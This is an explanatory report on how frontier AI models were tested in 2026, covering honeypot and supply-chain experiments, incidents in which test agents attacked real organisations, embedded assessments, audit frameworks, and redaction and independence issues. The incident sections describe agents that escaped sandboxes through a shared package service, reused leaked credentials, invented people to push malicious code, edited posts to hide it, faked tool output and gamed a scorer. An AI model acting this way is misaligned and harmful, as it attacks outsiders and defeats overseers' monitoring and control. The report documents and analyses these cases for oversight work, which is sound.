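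Greater ability could also explain why AISI's rate went up while OpenAI's went down. A supply-chain attack that involves using false identities and building trust takes planning. An earlier model might have had the same tendency to attempt one but failed to devise the plan or stopped partway. The honeypot was well within Sol's abilities, so the lower rate there is easier to attribute to better behaviour.

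Astra may also have recognised both setups as tests, with opposite effects. On OpenAI's honeypot problems, it often wrote about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and that suspicion gave it a reason to be careful. In AISI's simulations, it often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in them. It may have attacked the projects because it thought they did not exist. AISI says its result would be notably weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real.

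*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, offers a harsher explanation, that OpenAI has been patching one failure at a time without fixing the underlying problem. It cites the replayed coding tasks, where serious flags halved but minor ones, it claims, were almost as common as before. The system card shows that minor flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Astra also did well on some tests that OpenAI wrote after training had finished, which patching alone would not explain. AISI's results support the post better. Astra never touched a honeypot but attacked outside projects in 12% of runs, as one would expect if its training had covered some kinds of misconduct much better than others.

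*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also on LessWrong, objects more generally to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. That objection seems right for the claim in OpenAI's announcement. There is good evidence that Astra did not attack these two planted services, and fairly good evidence that it is much less likely than Sol to break rules in the settings OpenAI tried. The broader claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope is not well supported.

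OpenAI published AISI's findings in its own system card, next to the honeypot result, so a careful reader could compare the two on launch day. AISI published its comparison with earlier models a few weeks later.

AISI is running further experiments to find out how much Astra's behaviour depends on believing that a setting is fake. Even a clear answer might offer limited reassurance, because models can mistake real settings for fake ones. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that parts of their surroundings were simulated and acted on that belief.

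## Incidents during testing

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra tried to deceive language models that were playing the part of people. In July 2026, models under test had done similar things to real people. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked outsiders on the live internet during hacking tests.

Accounts of these incidents resemble medical case reports, in which doctors closely examine a single event after it happens. No earlier test score had revealed this behaviour.

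### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The models that broke into it were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI later adapted for its honeypot test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and ran each copy, or agent, in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other.

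The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for each other in it, and then used flaws in the service to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face login credentials that were already public and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the site's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

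Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model was involved. A technical report by OpenAI (2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

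OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. They decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

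### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour from inside the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, though some refused.

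Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these probably had no legitimate solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

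(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This complicates testing, because letting a model reason for longer is one of the main ways to find out what it can do.

The attack was also unnecessary, even for cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags that ExploitGym asked for. They had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions.

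Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in faking the output of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the fakes they saw were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

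The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The messages themselves support the broad story well, but the investigators may have judged the agents' motives too kindly.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

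AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across two cyber ranges and seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

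On 28 July, general network monitoring alerted AISI's security staff to unusual traffic leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour, but nobody had been watching the agents during the previous three days.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not break out of anything. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But this can't be the full explanation, because other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

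### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

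The search had missed some runs, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes all four:

| Model | What happened | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
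| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |

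All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about had left a connection open. The Claude models only had to use this connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws to get online.

### Misaligned models or badly isolated tests?

One reading of these incidents is that people made ordinary security mistakes, because the models had orders to hack something and the testers failed to keep them away from real targets. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, linked to AISI's report and described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off (Willison, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to the open connection and says that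 no model had decided to break out.

Anthropic at first took much the same view, and in July called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had been told they were in a simulation, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said about its beliefs.

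The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic restarted the run at various points and edited what the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

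An honest mistake would not explain this pattern well, since a model that attacked only because it thought nothing was real should become more careful as that belief becomes less plausible. Opus 4.7 looks somewhat better by this standard. It knew its target was real but assumed the attack was allowed, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was not allowed.

The Hugging Face breach is even harder to blame on poor isolation alone, because the agents broke through the isolation themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls would not be enough to prevent similar incidents. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), called the breach "a major warning shot".

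Both readings are partly right. A closed connection would have prevented the AISI and Anthropic incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. But poor isolation explains only how the models could reach real targets, not why they attacked them or why some of OpenAI's agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others had joined.

The setup affected how the models behaved as well as what they had the opportunity to do. When OpenAI later gave a model ChatGPT's instructions and harness, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is reassuring for ordinary users but much less so for testers, who often have to remove such protections to measure what a model can do.

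### Why these incidents don't give a rate

A single well-documented incident in July was enough to prove that isolated agents can find each other and jointly attack another company. Before then, a developer could reasonably have doubted this. The open question is how likely it is to happen again.

An incident can also show how a failure developed and where someone could have stopped it. The failure at OpenAI began with impossible tasks, then involved a shared service, a message board, an open route to the internet and finally Hugging Face. Better task checking, separate services or a different decision on 27 June might have stopped it.

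Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. These figures may both be accurate, because most of the 141,006 runs probably never put a model in a position where it was stuck and could reach a real target, while the simulation did so deliberately. Neither figure measures how often a customer's agent will end up in that position.

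Nine of AISI's 43 runs were bad, but that 21% is hard to treat as a rate because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine may have happened only because of an earlier one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that Mythos 5 was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

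A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Testers can turn an incident into a repeatable experiment, as AISI did when it measured how often GPT-6 Astra attempted a supply-chain attack. But such experiments, like other tests, may not be realistic enough to show how a model would behave in real use. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious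 Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

There may also be incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic discovered its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and one of them was already six months old. Its later search of 481 million transcripts makes it less likely that Anthropic has missed another serious case, but provides no evidence about other companies. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

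### Making the tests safer

All three organisations tightened their isolation. OpenAI now runs high-risk code in more strongly separated virtual machines and has barred it from reaching the internet, even through another service. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, although such access used to be the default for cyber ranges. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

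They have also begun to monitor tests in real time. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

The alarm of 27 June showed that an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

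Anthropic's results show the risk of relying on written reasoning alone. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

Developers are also trying to change what models do when they get stuck. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking task with no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tried one that also gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

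Safer tests may be less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It is now trying to build controls that let agents fetch the tools they need without reaching strangers. If those controls also block something useful, a model may score lower than it would have before August even though it is no less capable.

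## Assessments carried out inside the companies

The break-in at Hugging Face depended on a shared package service inside OpenAI, an alarm that staff had not acted on, and monitors that were not running. No ordinary test of the finished model would have revealed these. Most outside testers work through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. They can learn a lot about the model this way, but much less about the company that built it.

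### What an API leaves out

A company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released, and outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. Even then, they don't see how the company uses it. Staff may let the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor, with permissions no customer gets. The risk depends on those permissions and on how closely anyone monitors its work, as well as on the model itself.

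Training practices are just as hard to check. OpenAI avoids penalising a model for written reasoning that reveals misconduct, since such penalties could teach it to hide its intentions. If a later model showed less misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, a tester would need to know whether it had improved or had only learned to evade OpenAI's monitors. METR considers this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

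### Three levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January 2026. Each level adds to the one before:

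| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts, answers and written reasoning, including from versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Finding obvious weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning, the probability of each token, the safety filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Bringing out more of the model's abilities and attacking its safeguards more precisely |
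| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal calculations, direct access to the safety filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | Looking for hidden abilities and checking the company's own results |

The first two levels come with at least 20 business days for testing, and the third with more, although testers often get far less in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice and AL2 to the state of the art. They thought companies could already offer AL2. At the time, no outsider had tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

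Token probabilities show why deeper access can help. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester with black-box access would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A tester who can see the probability of each token can multiply them together and calculate the chance of that answer directly. (This works only for an exact wording chosen in advance, and a model can usually express the same dangerous idea in many ways.)

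But the same probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, which the company may want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures such as temporary accounts, activity logs and interfaces that never release the model itself. They also warn that one kind of access can't replace another. Even with complete documentation, a tester may still miss a hidden flaw that only white-box methods would reveal, and one week isn't enough time to read it all.

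### What each kind of audit could establish

The access levels describe what a tester receives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead start from how confident readers should be in an auditor's conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits that cover the company as well as its models:

| Level | Duration | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
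|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The company's own capability tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
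| AAL-3, high | Years | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company obeyed agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new ways of evading checks |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-1 mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor checks many of them against direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch a company that lies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

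The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but it describes these figures as very uncertain. Some of its many contributors work for testing organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if audits became standard. However, the paper also openly acknowledges how little these organisations' usual work can establish. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on API access and OpenAI's written answers, would fit at AAL-1.

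### Working from the inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which independent testers work with access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. They may inspect monitoring systems and training environments, read agent logs and incident reports, attend meetings, and interview the people who build and operate the safeguards.

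METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester using an API could not have found it, because it was not in a model.

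The second assessment was the six-day investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face breach. When the first set of transcripts proved too limited, the investigators could ask for a more complete set. But even on site, they could not question the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside testers continuously, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to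 share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Charnock and colleagues want these teams to cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can access, and whether models behave as intended throughout development. Because internal systems change constantly, they recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also recommend that a company that refuses a request for information should have to give the testers a specific reason.

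### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest published assessment of this kind, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. METR could not have answered this question through an API, but at Anthropic it could look for signs that research was already moving faster.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 person-weeks, compared with three for the March assessment. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to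 Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the assessment matched an AAL-2 audit in length and interviews, but probably fell short on access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved shared this judgement.

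The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR divided the rate at which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 by the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---:|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
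| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty within one method. Under some alternative methods, progress had hardly sped up. METR offers two explanations for why the figure was lower when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

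More fundamentally, the ratio is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points have become easier to gain at the top, scores will rise faster without any real acceleration.

Inside access raised the estimate slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but Mowshowitz argues that the internal models also changed the shape of the trend. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and steady progress otherwise. Including the internal models makes that explanation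 much harder to defend.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Faster progress could come from more computing power or more researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, a figure it calls substantially uncertain, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

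The 80% applies to the increase in pace, so it does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. Suppose the effects of the different causes simply add up. If the pace has doubled, AI's extra contribution is four fifths of the earlier pace, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, AI's extra contribution is about a third of the earlier pace (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). Because both the 80% share and the increase in pace are uncertain, the estimate of AI's contribution is very uncertain.

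METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasting AI progress, but the public can't properly examine the reasoning because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

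This is an unusually strong reason for secrecy, because evidence about what makes AI research faster could help other companies speed up theirs, which would increase the risk METR was investigating. But the public benchmark analysis allows anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one, and readers have to take METR's word that the undisclosed evidence supports about a twofold acceleration.

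Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might reach a different number, and outsiders cannot check METR's.

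Inside access was more clearly useful when METR compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

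The public statement, "less than two", was literally consistent with 1.97, but METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had much less reason to suspect this.

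### Who controls what the testers publish?

METR has worked under very different terms, even in 2026:

| Work | The company's power over publication | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the post; legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Publish anything that relied only on information that is now public |
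| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, with no veto over publication | Describe the redactions and say whether they were justified, without revealing their content |

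METR carried out the Sol evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement, as it had its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety, but OpenAI still had the legal right to block such conclusions. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. It still considered the work worthwhile and supported trying out such arrangements before making them formal.

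The terms for the embedded team look much better. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. It is unclear whether these categories would have left more of the evidence in METR's November report unredacted. Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and even a narrow category can cover the information a reader needs.

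METR's right to comment on redactions at least makes them harder to abuse. If a company removes an embarrassing but harmless passage, METR can say publicly that the redaction was unjustified. METR had already tried something similar in March, when it compared a public Anthropic report on sabotage risks with the unredacted original and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

Other terms would be much harder to defend, such as the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues mention, which could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the testers publish anything. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would distort the public record. If companies allowed ten assessments and withdrew from the three with the worst results, the public would see seven fairly favorable reports and might conclude that all was well.

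### Can a guest be an independent inspector?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Some METR employees also have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. METR discloses these ties. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

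Gyges wrote this in September. Anthropic has since announced that it would give up any veto over publication, which answers part of the criticism, and METR's experience answers a little more. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's objections to Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models included the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This is some evidence that METR can criticise its host without losing access, though METR had criticised a weak argument and had not accused Anthropic of wrongdoing.

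The finding of doubled progress was a poor test of METR's independence because it supported the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A report that gave regulators a reason to stop a profitable release would be a much harder test.

METR took no payment for the November assessment, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team that uses the company's laptops, offices and models can't be wholly independent operationally, however it is funded. A non-profit also needs other funding to do unpaid work, which limits how many people it can send.

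A more difficult problem is that the host can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded testers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. In the United States, some senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. An Illinois law, SB 315, now requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety requirements. This makes some outside scrutiny compulsory, but a company that picks its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

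### The case for confidentiality

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting some control over what evaluators disclose. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR accepts much of this. It thinks companies should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that it is very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

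Embedded testers may also learn things by accident, from an overheard conversation or an employee who says more than intended. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate workspaces, checks on material leaving the building, and a waiting period before a tester can join a competitor. They think that, with strong enough restrictions, testers might pose less risk than ordinary employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

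Legal risk is harder to manage. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI company could worry that an assessment would likewise become evidence against it. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping testers out. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling court demands, but think that developers will largely have to accept the possibility of damaging findings, since assessments are meant to find problems.

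Information that is too sensitive to publish can sometimes still be shared with a limited audience. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and supports a subpoena to obtain the information from Anthropic. Either approach would let someone besides METR and Anthropic judge whether the unpublished evidence supports a doubling.

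## Surveys of test reports and company responses

Few people will ever read an unredacted assessment, so most have to rely on what outside testers publish and on system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Several research groups have studied many of these documents to see what developers usually leave out and how often they publicly act on outside testers' findings.

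Outsiders carry out a minority of the tests that system cards mention. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 cards to the organisations behind them, and finds that 68% were the developers' own. About 166 came from outsiders, or roughly two per card, and the same few organisations appear repeatedly. Some of these organisations receive money from developers whose models they test.

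### What three safety reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM is a checklist of what a reader needs to interpret a score, such as the number of questions, how the tester elicited the model's abilities, and how well human experts do on the same test.

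For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report gave partial or full information about at least one test. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

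No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions.

Some of the omissions could change a reader's mind. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (One of these comparisons flatters Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.)

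OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score of 59% on that virology test. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question, and both models may have reached the most that this easier format could measure. When SecureBio, which made the test, later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that its own format might hide a difference between the models.

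These judgements look fairly reliable. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, all three then settled their disagreements, and the developers' safety teams had a chance to object. But McCaslin also led the team that wrote STREAM, and the standard didn't exist when the developers published their reports. The standard also doesn't rate the quality of a test, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a bad test thoroughly.

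Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse.

### Reports in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more developers and more recent models. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

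The top four described some of their elicitation, such as the tools they gave a model or how much computation it could use. xAI mentioned only that it had tested a version without safeguards, and the other four mentioned nothing. It is hard to tell whether reporting had improved since 2025, because the institute recorded which techniques a developer mentioned, while Reed and colleagues asked whether the description was good enough.

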